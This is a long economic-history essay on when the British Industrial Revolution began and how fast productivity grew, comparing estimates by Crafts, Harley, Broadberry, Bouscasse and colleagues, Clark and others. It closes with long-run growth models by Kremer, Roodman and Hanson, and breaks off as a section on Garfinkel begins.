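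Suppose, for illustration, that cotton and iron make up 12 per cent of industry and grow fivefold, while everything else grows by half. Total industrial output then rises by 92 per cent. If a historian has records for cotton, iron and another 44 per cent of industry, and scales them all up as Hoffmann did, the weight of cotton and iron goes from 12 to 21 per cent and output appears to rise by 125 per cent. Harley instead scaled up only the slower industries. That is also an assumption, but a safer one, because the missing industries could not have included another that grew like cotton.

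Measuring prices was the other large problem. Deane and Cole estimated nineteenth-century output by adding up people's incomes in money and dividing by a price index. If money incomes stay the same while prices fall by 20 per cent, real output has risen by 25 per cent, but an index that falls by 30 per cent would make the rise seem to be 43 per cent. Crafts (2019) argues in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* that Deane and Cole used an inappropriate index and so greatly overstated growth in the early nineteenth century.

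Crafts also recalculated productivity growth using growth accounting, which subtracts the growth of capital and labour, each weighted by its share of national income, from the growth of output. If output grows by 2 per cent a year, capital by 1.5 per cent with a weight of 0.4, and labour by 1 per cent with a weight of 0.6, the inputs explain 1.2 points and productivity growth is the other 0.8. Any error in output growth therefore causes an equal error in productivity growth. The older figures below come from Charles Feinstein and his colleagues in the early 1980s, and those for the early periods relied on Deane and Cole.

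| Measure and period | Older estimate, per year | Crafts's estimate, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity, 1801–1830 | 1.3% (doubles in about 54 years) | 0.19% (doubles in about 370 years) |
| Labour productivity, 1856–1873 | 1.3%, per worker | 2.06%, per hour worked |
| Labour productivity, 1873–1899 | 1.2%, per worker | 1.18%, per hour worked |

The revision moves the fastest growth of the nineteenth century from its first three decades to its third quarter, after Rostow's "drive to maturity" had ended. Crafts concludes that growth accelerated slowly, with "no Rostovian take off". The policy institute ITIF (2020), summarizing another of his papers, puts labour productivity growth at less than 0.4 per cent a year from 1770 to 1830, rising to about 0.8 per cent by 1860.

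Growth was slow despite the famous inventions of the period because the new machines affected only a small part of the economy. Crafts estimates that steam power added 0.014 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1760 and 1830, even though Watt's engine was on the market for most of that time.

One weakness of the new figures is that nobody knows very accurately how many hours people worked. In one rival set of estimates, hours rise so much between 1760 and 1800 that output per hour would have fallen. Crafts, in *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution*, also found that industrial labour productivity rose faster than the 1980s revisions had suggested, though still more slowly than earlier writers had claimed. Historians now think that more people already worked in industry in the mid-eighteenth century than he and Harley had assumed. Fewer workers must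 then have moved into industry afterwards, so each one accounts for more of the growth in output.

### Counting output back to 1270

Stephen Broadberry and his colleagues instead tried to count what the country produced. For farming, Broadberry and van Leeuwen multiplied the acreage of each crop by its yield, using farm accounts and probate inventories, the lists of goods that people left when they died. They subtracted the grain that farmers kept for seed or fed to working animals. For livestock, they combined the number of animals with slaughter rates and the meat, milk or wool from each. They measured the output of printers by the number of new English book titles.

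In Broadberry and van Leeuwen's series, growth in industrial output accelerated from about 1740 to about 1840, and growth in services from about 1780. Farming did not slow down in the third quarter of the eighteenth century, contrary to what Crafts and Harley had thought. The totals for 1700 to 1830 are close to those of Crafts and Harley, which is reassuring because the farming figures rest on different evidence. The services series is the weakest, since Broadberry and van Leeuwen assumed that domestic service grew in line with the population.

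In a 2015 book, Broadberry and four co-authors estimated output per person back to 1270. Bouscasse and colleagues describe the result as slow but steady growth from the start of the series. By this measure, growth was already under way when the records start, so it did not begin in 1600 or 1783.

But output per person can rise without a gain in productivity. When plague killed much of the English population in the fourteenth century, each survivor had more land and so produced more, even if farming methods had not improved. English real wages rose by 161 per cent between 1270 and 1440. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute almost all of the large swings in wages before 1600 to changes in population, and they measure productivity by removing the effect of population.

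### Getting productivity from wages

Their simplest model is an economy in which output, Y, depends on productivity, A, a fixed amount of land, Z, and the number of workers, L:

Y = A × Z^α × L^(1−α)

The number α (alpha) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much land matters. When α is high, extra workers on the same land add little. Employers who compete for workers pay a wage, W, equal to what one more worker adds to output. In this economy, that is

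W = (1−α) × A × Z^α × L^(−α)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Neither α nor the amount of land changes, so those terms combine into a constant. If the number of workers is also proportional to the population, then

log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log population

Bouscasse and colleagues use long series of unskilled building workers' wages and of population. The population estimates are based on parish registers from 1540 onwards and on manorial and tax records before that. Once α is known, productivity is the only unknown.

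They estimate α from the Black Death, which struck England in 1348. The plague reduced the number of workers but presumably left productivity unchanged, in which case α is the rise in the log wage divided by the fall in log population. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gives an α of 0.70. They skip the 1350s because the Statute of Labourers, a law of 1351, was meant to hold wages at their pre-plague level.

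Suppose a plague kills a third of the population and wages then rise by a third. The logarithm of population falls by 0.405 and that of wages rises by 0.288, so α is 0.288 ÷ 0.405, or 0.71. Three centuries later, the population is 50 per cent larger than before the plague, a rise of 0.405 in the logarithm. With no change in productivity, the log wage should have fallen by 0.71 × 0.405, or 0.288, leaving wages a quarter lower than before the plague. If wages are instead the same as before the plague, log productivity must have risen by 0.288, a gain of about a third.

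England in 1630 had almost exactly the same wages and population as in 1300. In between, the population had halved and recovered, and wages had risen and fallen back. If productivity had grown, wages would have been higher in 1630 at the same population, so Bouscasse and colleagues infer that it did not grow over that period. After 1630, wages and population started to rise together, which can't happen in their model unless productivity is growing.

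The method relies on wages matching what workers add to output, which is a strong assumption for a country with serfs. Bouscasse and colleagues chose building workers partly because they were freer than villeins, the unfree peasants who owed labour to a lord. If employers always underpaid by the same proportion, the estimates would not change. If workers gradually gained bargaining power, their rising pay would look like productivity growth. Because this bias could make growth appear where there was none, the finding of no growth before 1600 looks safer and the estimate of later growth slightly less so.

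The estimate of no productivity growth before 1600 also has a margin of error, from about minus 1 to plus 2 per cent a decade in the simple model. World population figures imply growth of about 0.4 per cent a decade between 1200 and 1500, which falls inside that range. At that rate productivity would take about 1,700 years to double, so the difference from zero hardly matters for dating a revolution.

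### An estimated break and an assumed one

Bouscasse and colleagues let the growth rate change twice and estimated the date of the first change, which could fall anywhere between 1550 and 1800. In the simple model the probability peaks at 1600 and stays high for the next two decades. The probability of a break before 1640 is only 59 per cent, and before 1680 it is 73 per cent, so 1600 is approximate and the change might have come decades later. The evidence for 1600 is stronger in their fuller models. Using different wage series and Broadberry's population figures barely changed the results.

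In the simple model, productivity rose by 34 per cent between 1600 and 1680, before the Glorious Revolution of 1688. Some economists credit growth to that revolution because it strengthened Parliament and, in their view, made property secure. But growth was 3.2 per cent a decade up to 1640, 4.2 per cent from 1640 to 1680 and 4.5 per cent from 1680 to 1810, so neither the Civil War nor the Glorious Revolution produced a visible jump.

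However, Bouscasse and colleagues fixed the second change at 1810 to represent the Industrial Revolution. We can use their work to estimate how much faster productivity grew after 1810 than before, but not as evidence that the change happened in 1810 rather than 1783 or 1830.

The size of that change depends heavily on what they assume about land:

| Model | Growth per decade before 1600 | From 1600 to about 1810 | After 1810 |
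|---|---|---|---|
| Simple: land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| Capital added, importance of land fixed | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Preferred: importance of land falls after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

In the first two models, productivity grows about five times as fast after 1810 as before, and doubles in roughly 40 to 45 years. In the preferred model, it grows two and a half times as fast as before and doubles in about 140 years. The ranges around the preferred estimates overlap, at 1 to 4 per cent a decade before 1810 and 3 to 8 per cent after, so the acceleration is less certain than it looks in the table.

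The reason is that England's population grew from about 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. In the simple equation, with α at 0.70, that increase should have cut wages by more than half. Wages rose, so productivity must have more than doubled just to offset the population growth. If land matters less, extra people reduce wages less, and a smaller gain in productivity can explain the same figures.

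Bouscasse and colleagues have good reason to think that land became less important. Before steam, most energy came from firewood, draught animals and human muscle, which all need land for trees or food, whereas coal does not. If land had stayed as important as before, rents should have risen sharply as labour and capital grew, but after 1760 they rose only modestly. From this, the researchers use their model to infer that the importance of land fell by almost half between 1760 and 1860. The starting date is again partly a convention. They chose the 1760s because historians traditionally date the start of the Industrial Revolution to that decade, and because figures for capital begin in 1760.

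The preferred model is more realistic, but it defines productivity more narrowly. It treats the move from land to coal as a change in the structure of the economy and attributes only the remaining growth to productivity. Bouscasse and colleagues accept that the choice depends on how detailed a model one wants. The 16 per cent figure is more relevant for someone who thinks coal power was the Industrial Revolution, because the preferred model excludes much of that event from productivity. The 5 per cent figure suits someone who wants to know how much better people became at turning a given set of inputs into goods.

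Smaller choices also change the estimates. If people worked more days each year after 1600, as one recent series suggests, estimated growth is 3 per cent a decade before 1800 and 6 per cent after 1810. In an essay on an earlier draft, Steinsson gave 3 per cent a decade after 1600 and 4 per cent between 1760 and 1860, and called the acceleration minimal. Both the draft and the published paper date the start of growth to 1600, but the growth rate rises by a third in the draft and more than doubles in the published paper.

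### Clark's flat line

The economic historian Gregory Clark had earlier built the most comprehensive productivity series for England, and his results are very different. In his figures, productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. It fell after 1450, and the growth after 1600 only made up for that fall.

Clark used prices to estimate productivity growth, taking a weighted average of changes in wages, rents and the return on capital. The reasoning is that if an economy gets more output from the same inputs, somebody must be earning more. The approach is sound in principle, but small errors in the weights add up over four centuries. Clark himself wrote that the swings in his series, if real, would be "quite inexplicable".

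Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity was 95 per cent higher in 1850 than in 1500. They trace part of the gap between their estimate and Clark's to an error in his 2010 series, which created a false drop of more than a fifth between 1540 and 1550. Clark corrected the error in 2016, but his series still ends no higher than its fifteenth-century level. The rest of the gap comes from the weights and from different figures for wages, rents and returns. Robert Allen's separate estimates support Bouscasse and colleagues, showing that agricultural productivity rose by 162 per cent between 1500 and 1850. It is hard to see how a country could more than double productivity in farming, its largest industry, and end up no more productive overall.

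### An early start and a later acceleration

Other evidence supports a start around 1600. Bouscasse and colleagues cite research showing that the share of workers in farming was stable in the sixteenth century and began a long fall around 1600, when output per worker also began to rise in farming, industry and services. Part of this research uses Broadberry's output figures, so the series that shows slow growth from 1270 also contains a change around 1600.

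Coal has a similar history. Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce the historian E. A. Wrigley's estimates of energy use in England and Wales, which give these doubling times:

| Period | Coal use at start and end (petajoules a year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1560–1700 | 7 to 84 | about 39 years |
| 1700–1750 | 84 to 141 | about 67 years |
| 1750–1800 | 141 to 409 | about 33 years |
| 1800–1850 | 409 to 1,689 | about 24 years |

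Coal supplied about a tenth of the country's energy in 1560 and half of it by 1700, before anyone had built a working steam engine for sale. The quantities were still small, and the steepest rise came after 1800, when total energy use more than tripled in fifty years. The change therefore dates to the seventeenth century if measured by coal's share of energy, but to the nineteenth if measured by the amount burned.

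The evidence for a later acceleration is good, but its date is less certain than the date when growth began. Crafts's figure for 1801 to 1830, 0.19 per cent a year, is about 2 per cent a decade, the same rate that Bouscasse and colleagues find for the two centuries before 1800. The two methods treat land differently, so the match may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that most of the acceleration Bouscasse and colleagues measure after 1810 came well after that date, and Crafts's peak in the third quarter of the nineteenth century also suggests this.

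Wages give yet another date, because they did not improve during Rostow's take-off. According to Bouscasse and colleagues, English real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800, even though productivity was rising, because the population was growing so fast. They rose sharply only after 1800, and in some other wage series the rise began a few decades later.

These figures all cover the whole country, and critics such as Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson object that national averages can hide sudden change in particular industries and regions. In the averages, productivity growth began around 1600, or a few decades later, and reached its nineteenth-century peak between the 1850s and the 1870s, so no single date can mark both its beginning and its acceleration. Measured from that start to that peak, the British transition lasted about 250 years, compared with the 20 that Rostow allowed for his take-off.

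## The case that national averages hide a sudden change

A national growth rate is an average of industries' growth rates, weighted by their size, so a small industry can be transformed without changing the national rate much. In *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*, Joel Mokyr (1999) describes a hypothetical economy whose modern industries start at 10 per cent of output and grow by 4 per cent a year, while everything else grows by 1 per cent. National growth is only 1.3 per cent a year at first and 1.39 per cent ten years later. It reaches 2.5 per cent only after 74 years, when the modern industries match the rest in size.

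British industries differed even more than this. Mokyr takes the following growth rates from Crafts, whose low national figures are the main evidence against a sudden change:

| Industry | Output growth per year, 1700–1760 | Output growth per year, 1760–1800 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 1.37% (doubles in about 51 years) | 7.57% (about 9 years) |
| Iron | 0.60% (about 116 years) | 4.10% (about 17 years) |
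| Linen | 1.25% (about 56 years) | 1.44% (about 48 years) |
| Leather | 0.25% (about 278 years) | 0.57% (about 122 years) |

Cotton output little more than doubled in the sixty years before 1760, then rose about eighteenfold in the next forty. Someone can therefore accept Crafts's national figures and still believe there was a sharp break in cotton and iron.

Falling prices also kept national income from rising as fast as output in the new industries. Harley (2019), in *The Industrial Revolution in General Equilibrium*, notes that by the late 1820s the price of a standard piece of printing cloth, relative to other goods, was about a fifth of what it had been in the early 1780s. Britain sold much of its cloth abroad, so foreign buyers got part of the gain. Between 1800 and 1850 the price of British exports fell by nearly half relative to imports.

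Javier Cuenca argued that cotton prices fell faster than Crafts and Harley had assumed, and that real output had therefore grown faster. His revision raises the growth of industrial output in the late eighteenth century from 1.27 to 2.61 per cent a year. Crafts and Harley replied that his prices would make cotton a far larger part of British industry in 1770 than historians had thought. Even if Cuenca is right, national output grew by about 1.4 per cent a year between 1760 and 1801 instead of 1 per cent, which is still not a sudden jump.

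### Regions and uncounted workers

In *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (1990 working paper; journal article 1992), Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson use the wool industry to show why they think national accounts are the wrong place to look for a revolution. British output of woollen cloth rose by 150 per cent during the eighteenth century, which gradual growth could explain. But Yorkshire's share of that output rose from about 20 per cent to about 60 per cent.

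If we set national output in 1700 at 100, Yorkshire made 20 and the rest of the country 80. A century later the total was 250, of which Yorkshire made 150 and the rest 100. Yorkshire's output rose seven and a half times, doubling about every 34 years, while output elsewhere rose by a quarter. National output doubled about every 76 years, much more slowly than Yorkshire's and much faster than the rest of the country's. Berg and Hudson argue that Yorkshire could not have grown so much without new kinds of cloth, new credit arrangements, new trading links and some new techniques.

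They also give reasons to treat regions as separate economies. Most canals served the region that paid for them, and manufacturers raised most of their capital locally. In a single national labour market, workers would have moved until wages evened out, but between the 1760s and the 1790s wages in the industrial north rose further above wages elsewhere.

More recent work on occupations supports them. Leigh Shaw-Taylor directs a Cambridge project that uses wills, baptism registers and censuses to find out what men did for a living. *When did England and Wales industrialise?* (Shaw-Taylor, 2025) reports that Norfolk was the most industrial county in 1700, with 60 per cent of its men in manufacturing and construction. Its textile industry then collapsed. Between 1761 and 1817 the industrial share of the workforce fell in most counties but rose in the Midlands and the north-west. The historian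 Marie Rowlands, quoted by Mokyr, writes that the coal-fired blast furnace arrived in south Staffordshire in 1766 and transformed the economy, settlements and landscape within a generation.

Part of this was industry moving from one region to another, however. When cloth-making left Norfolk for Yorkshire, Yorkshire gained more than the country did. The regional evidence shows that people in some places lived through a sudden change, but adding up only the fastest regions would exaggerate the change in Britain as a whole.

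Berg and Hudson's other main complaint is that the accounts leave out women and children, whose share of the manufacturing workforce probably peaked during the Industrial Revolution. Official statistics and wage books mostly omitted them, and Crafts used occupational estimates based on burial records, which seldom give a woman's occupation. Employers often tried out new machines and stricter discipline on women and children first. The early spinning jenny had a horizontal wheel that best suited children aged nine to twelve.

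This is good evidence that work changed, but it doesn't show that productivity grew faster. Counting more workers lowers output per worker, unless historians have missed the workers' output too. A better reason to think Crafts underestimated growth is that his sample leaves out industries such as food processing, distilling, furniture and engineering. Berg and Hudson also argue that measured productivity may stay low during a revolution, because early machines break down and soon become obsolete, and workers have yet to learn how to use them. That could explain the slow growth, but it also means slow growth can't count against their view.

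In their 1992 restatement, which Mokyr quotes, Crafts and Harley wrote that industrial innovations had created "a genuine Industrial Revolution" in Britain's economic and social structure, although the effect on growth was modest. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what to measure. Berg later wrote that industrial growth took place over the whole eighteenth century and not only its last quarter.

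### Coal and the limits of land

E. A. Wrigley argued that the break came with the move from firewood and muscle power, which need land, to coal, which needs very little. In what he called an organic economy, which gets nearly all its energy and materials from plants, a field that grows firewood can't also grow wheat, so growth makes land scarcer until the shortage stops further growth. Mokyr, citing Wrigley, notes that Adam Smith, David Ricardo and Thomas Malthus knew about the new technology, yet most economists of the time rejected the idea of sustained growth. On Wrigley's argument, they were right about the organic economy, which Britain was leaving.

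Wrigley's figures for coal use allow a rough calculation of how much land coal saved. If an acre of managed woodland yields 30 gigajoules of firewood a year, replacing the coal burned in England and Wales with firewood would have taken about 3 million acres in 1700, 14 million in 1800 and 56 million in 1850. The two countries cover about 37 million acres, so at some point in the 1830s or 1840s coal began to supply more energy than firewood could have, even if all their land had been woodland.

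National output figures do not show the shift from wood to coal, because a ton of iron counts the same whichever fuel made it. But the shift was not sudden, since coal use had grown for centuries before coal supplied more energy than the land could have. Wrigley's argument strongly supports calling the transition a revolution, but it gives little reason to think it was quick.

### Temin's test of how widely innovation spread

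Crafts and Harley's lower growth rates imply that productivity grew little outside a few famous industries. According to *The Book of T*, an essay on this debate, almost all of their reduction fell on the rest of the economy. An earlier estimate was that these other sectors added 0.55 percentage points to annual national productivity growth. Crafts cut this to 0.07 and Harley to 0.02.

*Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution* (Temin, 1997) tested this using trade, since most industries lacked direct records of productivity. In Temin's model, a country exports a good if its productivity advantage in making it is larger than the wage gap. Suppose British wages are 1.5 times foreign wages and a British hatter makes 1.6 times as many hats as a foreign one. British hats are then slightly cheaper, so Britain exports them. If only cotton-spinning improves, foreign demand for British cotton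 raises wages throughout Britain, perhaps to 1.8 times the foreign level. British hats become too expensive, and Britain starts to import hats. If hat-making improves as well, Britain can keep exporting hats.

Temin found that in 1850 Britain was still exporting linen worth £4.7 million and assorted metal goods worth more than £5 million, along with beer, glass, soap, candles, hats and books. Apart from silks, clocks and a few textiles, it imported almost nothing but food and raw materials. He concluded that many industries had improved.

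Harley and Crafts (2000), in *Simulating the Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution*, answered with a computer model of British trade. Britain had a growing population and limited farmland, so it had to import more food and pay for it with exports. Foreigners would buy more cotton goods only at lower prices, which limited how much food cotton exports could pay for. Older industries therefore went on exporting even though they had not become more productive.

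In a working-paper version of the model, exports of these other manufactures rise 2.3-fold between 1770 and 1841 without any improvement in how people made them, close to the actual 2.1-fold rise. If the model assumes that extra farm workers can always produce as much food as the earlier ones, exports rise only 1.2-fold, so the need for food drives the result. The model does much worse on metal goods, predicting a 31-fold rise in exports when the actual rise was about 4.5-fold. Still, it shows that Temin's pattern does not require widespread innovation.

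The pattern is also weak evidence about timing. Harley points out that Britain already exported a wide range of manufactures by the mid-eighteenth century, with North America as the main market for the newer ones. Some of the breadth that Temin found for 1850 may therefore predate the Industrial Revolution.

### A workforce that had already moved

Shaw-Taylor uses national figures to date the move into industry much earlier than most historians had. About 17 per cent of men in England and Wales worked in manufacturing and construction in 1381, 30 per cent in 1601 and 43 per cent in 1701. The share then stayed nearly flat until 1900. The French share was only 16 per cent at the start of the eighteenth century. Measured by men's jobs, industrialization happened mainly between about 1550 and 1700 and was over before the first cotton mills opened.

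This seems to support gradual change, but it also strengthens the case for a break in technology. If industrial output triples while the industrial workforce doubles, output per worker rises by half. If the workforce grows by only half, output per worker doubles. Shaw-Taylor (2026), in *The occupational structure of Britain c.1379-1911*, concludes that labour productivity in manufacturing grew twice as fast during the Industrial Revolution as Crafts and Broadberry had estimated. He infers that new technology spread much more widely than their accounts suggest, as Temin also concluded.

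The new rate depends on estimates of women's work, which was rarely recorded before 1851. There are no reliable figures even for men between 1381 and 1601, so the start date of about 1550 is inferred from other evidence. The 1601 figure is also uncertain because mostly richer people left wills, and the project had to correct for this. The flat share after 1701 is more certain because baptism registers and then censuses cover much of the period.

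### Why steam took so long to matter

Steam power spread slowly even after the technology worked. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated its effect on output per worker by adding the gain from having more engines to the gain from cheaper power. The gain from more engines is the growth rate of steam power per worker multiplied by the engines' share of national income. Between 1800 and 1830 steam power per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year, but income from engines was only 0.4 per cent of national income, so the gain from more engines was about 0.02 percentage points a year.

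Steam's total contribution was 0.01 points a year between 1760 and 1800 and 0.02 between 1800 and 1830. It rose to 0.20 between 1830 and 1850, peaked at 0.38 between 1850 and 1870, and then fell to 0.21. Railways accounted for about two-thirds of the peak.

In 1830, sixty years after Watt's patent, water wheels still supplied as much power as steam engines, about 160,000 horsepower each. Early engines ran at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. In both 1800 and 1830, a textile mill in a district with cheap coal paid about £20 a year for each horsepower of steam. High-pressure engines were much more efficient, but mills could not use them economically until engineers developed a better boiler in the early 1840s. By 1870 the cost had fallen to £8, and steam supplied nine times as much power as water.

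These estimates leave out benefits to other businesses that engine owners were not paid for. Crafts thinks these benefits were negligible before 1850, because inventors had developed the main textile machines for other sources of power. For the same reason, technology as a whole could have mattered much more than steam did. Crafts (2004), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, found that new technology, including the equipment that embodied it, explained all of the acceleration in labour productivity.

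The economist Paul David described a similar delay for electricity in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), in which he tried to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. In 1900, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, only 3 per cent of homes had electric light, and electric motors drove less than 5 per cent of factory machinery.

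A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, so owners stacked the machines on several floors around it. Replacing the engine with one big electric motor kept the same shafts, belts and layout, and gained almost nothing. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, summarizing David's argument, explains that the large gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. But they had to redesign the factory as well as buy the motors, and few would scrap a working building to do it.

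Electricity gave American productivity its main boost about 40 years after the first generating stations. Crafts estimates the equivalent delay for Watt's steam engine at about 80 years, or about 100 in the published version of his steam paper. Berg and Hudson cite a lag of about 40 years between the rise in British patents and the rise in productivity growth. An invention can therefore be well known for decades but still be too expensive, rare or badly suited to existing workplaces to affect national output.

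The length of the transition therefore depends on where we look for it:

| Dated by | Start marker | End marker | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Watt and Arkwright patent their machines, 1769 | First Watt engine for a cotton mill, 1785 | 16 years |
| Leading region (south Staffordshire) | Coal-fired blast furnace arrives, 1766 | Local economy and landscape transformed, a generation later | about 30 years |
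| National output | Watt's patent, 1769 | Steam's largest contribution to productivity growth, 1850–1870 | about 80 to 100 years |

### Whether "Industrial Revolution" is a misnomer

Some historians think a change this slow should not be called a revolution. John Clapham and Herbert Heaton, leading economic historians of the 1930s and 1940s, avoided the term. Rondo Cameron, the best-known recent critic, wrote in 1990 that scholars who took the term seriously "should know better". He thought it misleading because the change was neither sudden nor only industrial, and because people at the time had not noticed a revolution. Jonathan Hughes also objected that the change was not sudden, since the period from 1760 to 1830 lasted seventy years. Jonathan Clark denied that England had an industrial revolution before 1832. Immanuel Wallerstein placed technological revolutions between 1550 and 1750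 and after 1850, but none in between.

Mokyr replies that "Industrial Revolution" is a name historians gave to a set of events, so it should be judged by whether it helps people understand each other, and nobody has found a better one. He also rejects the argument that contemporaries were unaware of a revolution. Historians still use the name "classical antiquity", though nobody in the Roman Empire thought of themselves as living in it, and many Britons did notice the change. The merchant and statistician Patrick Colquhoun wrote of the "wonder and astonishment" that the progress of manufactures inspired, and Ricardo added a chapter on machinery and its effect on jobs to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy*.

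Mokyr also argues that a revolution can be slow. Political revolutions rarely follow a period without change, and historians judge them partly by how much they changed and how long the effects lasted. Earlier periods of growth in Britain had ended in stagnation, but growth after 1760 continued. He says most of the historians who see a sharp break study technology, while those who study national output mostly see none.

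The test of permanence can't be applied while the change is happening, though. Mokyr acknowledges that in 1815 nobody could tell whether the progress in manufacturing would last, and some economists expected it to stop.

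## One long acceleration or a series of separate breaks

A few economists think a single process has been speeding up world growth since prehistory, which would make the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions stretches of one curve. Others think each revolution replaced one steady rate of growth with a much faster one. This matters for dating because a revolution has a beginning only on the second view, and all the rival dates for farming and industry depend on there being one.

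### More people, more ideas

Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) gives the best-known account of steady acceleration, which combines two older ideas. The first is that people can share a technique without using it up, as when a million farmers copy one farmer's better way to plant wheat. Twice as many people should produce about twice as many useful ideas, and everyone can use all of them. The second, from Malthus, is that for most of history better techniques led to more people rather than richer people, so population kept pace with technology.

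Kremer predicted that over most of history the growth rate of population would be proportional to its size. Suppose that 10 million people think of enough improvements to raise their food supply by 1 per cent a century, and their numbers grow at the same rate. Once there are 20 million of them, they improve the food supply by 2 per cent a century, and the population grows by 2 per cent a century too. Kremer's statistical tests supported the prediction. He also compared societies that had no contact with each other, and found faster technological change and population growth in those that had started with more people.

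The same idea can describe economic output, Y:

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

The left side is how much output rises each year. The number a sets the pace, and b measures how strongly the size of the economy affects its growth rate. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, aY^b. If b is 0, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If b is above 0, the growth rate rises as the economy grows. If b is 1, as in Kremer's prediction, doubling the economy doubles its growth rate.

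Under this law, the time that output takes to double from any level Y is

T = (1 − 2^(−b)) ÷ (abY^b)

For the next doubling, Y is twice as large, so Y^b is 2^b times as large and the doubling takes 2^(−b) times as long. The factor is the same for every later doubling. If b is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If b is 0.55, it takes 0.68 times as long, so a doubling of 1,000 years is followed by doublings of about 683, 467, 319 and 218 years. (The same factor bears on a rule that some writers use for AI takeoff, which compares a four-year doubling of output with a one-year doubling.)

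The curve has no natural start date because no doubling stands out from the rest. People living through the 218-year doubling would think growth in their own time was uniquely fast and everything earlier was almost flat, but so would people living through the 683-year doubling. A historian could choose a threshold, such as the first doubling to take less than 300 years, but nothing in the process changes at that point.

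The shrinking doubling times add up to a finite total, about 3,155 years in this example, after which output would be infinite. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population has not kept to that curve. According to an essay David Roodman wrote for his employer, the funder Open Philanthropy, population growth had peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and had since fallen by half.

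### Roodman's version, with chance included

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) adds randomness to the law. In this model, output receives a small random push up or down at every moment, and later growth starts from the resulting level, so a plague can delay all later growth. Roodman fitted the model to estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. His preferred estimate of b is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

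Roodman ran his model thousands of times from the same starting point. In one of the twenty runs he plotted for Open Philanthropy, output becomes infinite by 3000 BCE, while in others it still hasn't by 5000 CE. The real series mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated ones. In runs that start from 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047. Roodman doesn't expect output to become infinite. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could grow explosively, most plausibly through AI, or collapse.

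The fit looks less close when we compare doubling times. The middle column below comes from Roodman's output figures. The last column shows how long each doubling would have taken over the same range of output if growth had followed his fitted law with no randomness.

| Period | Doubling time in the output series | Doubling time under the fitted law |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | about 14,900 years | about 4,100 years |
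| 5000–1000 BCE | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 550 | 630 |
| 1–1000 CE | 1,600 | 390 |
| 1000–1500 | 420 | 270 |
| 1500–1700 | 370 | 190 |
| 1700–1820 | 130 | 150 |
| 1820–1913 | 49 | 88 |
| 1913–2000 | 23 | 32 |
| 2000–2019 | 19 | 12 |

Doubling times get much shorter over twelve thousand years, but not steadily. Compared with the law's prediction, growth was about a quarter as fast in the first millennium CE and nearly twice as fast in the nineteenth century.

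Roodman tested whether chance could explain such gaps. He fitted his model only to figures up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years many times. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. He repeated the test for 1870 and 1913, using all the earlier figures each time, and actual output was above the 90th percentile in both years. Output since 1990 has been well below the median. He concluded that nineteenth-century growth had probably broken with the past, even though he had made the most careful case for steady acceleration.

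### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson models history as a few separate periods, each with its own constant doubling time. He treats a new way of making a living as a small, fast-growing economy inside a large, slow one, as in Mokyr's example of modern industries.

Hanson first added the modes together, and then tried a formula that lets one mode replace another more or less abruptly:

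output = (x^c + y^c)^(1/c)

Here x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one. If c is 1, this is simple addition. A large c makes output switch quickly to whichever mode is larger, and a c near 0 blends them over a long time. The fitted results were:

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the larger mode |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | in place from 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4850 BCE |
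| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The value of c was 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry, so Hanson called the first sharp and the second smooth. He suggested that farming competed with foraging for land and labour, while industry and farming helped each other. Measured in years, however, the change to industry is the faster one. On his figures, the new mode's weight in the growth rate rose from 10 to 90 per cent over about 2,400 years for farming, but takes only about 430 years for industry. The farming transition was sharp only relative to the doubling time of the mode it replaced. Its 2,400 years are about 1 per cent of the doubling time under foraging, while industry's 430 years are nearly half of the doubling time under farming.

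Even if growth came in distinct phases, it isn't settled when industry began. In the version where Hanson simply adds the growth modes together, a mode with a 58-year doubling time takes over in 1730 and one with a 15-year doubling time takes over in 1903. In the version he preferred, industry becomes the larger part of the economy only in 2020. The two versions fit about equally well, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 per cent respectively.

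The best single accelerating curve had an average error of 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004. This comparison supports Hanson's models less than it seems to, because they have eight adjustable parameters and the curve has at most three. Hanson also used his models to guess that if the next growth mode speeds growth up as much as earlier ones did, world output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. That narrow range is based on three past jumps, one of them from the growth of animal brains to the growth of the human population.

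### Garfinkel's test of the early figures

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, checked whether the historical data support steady acceleration. Everybody agrees that growth rose around the Industrial Revolution, but not about whether it had been rising all along, so he concentrated on the earlier centuries.

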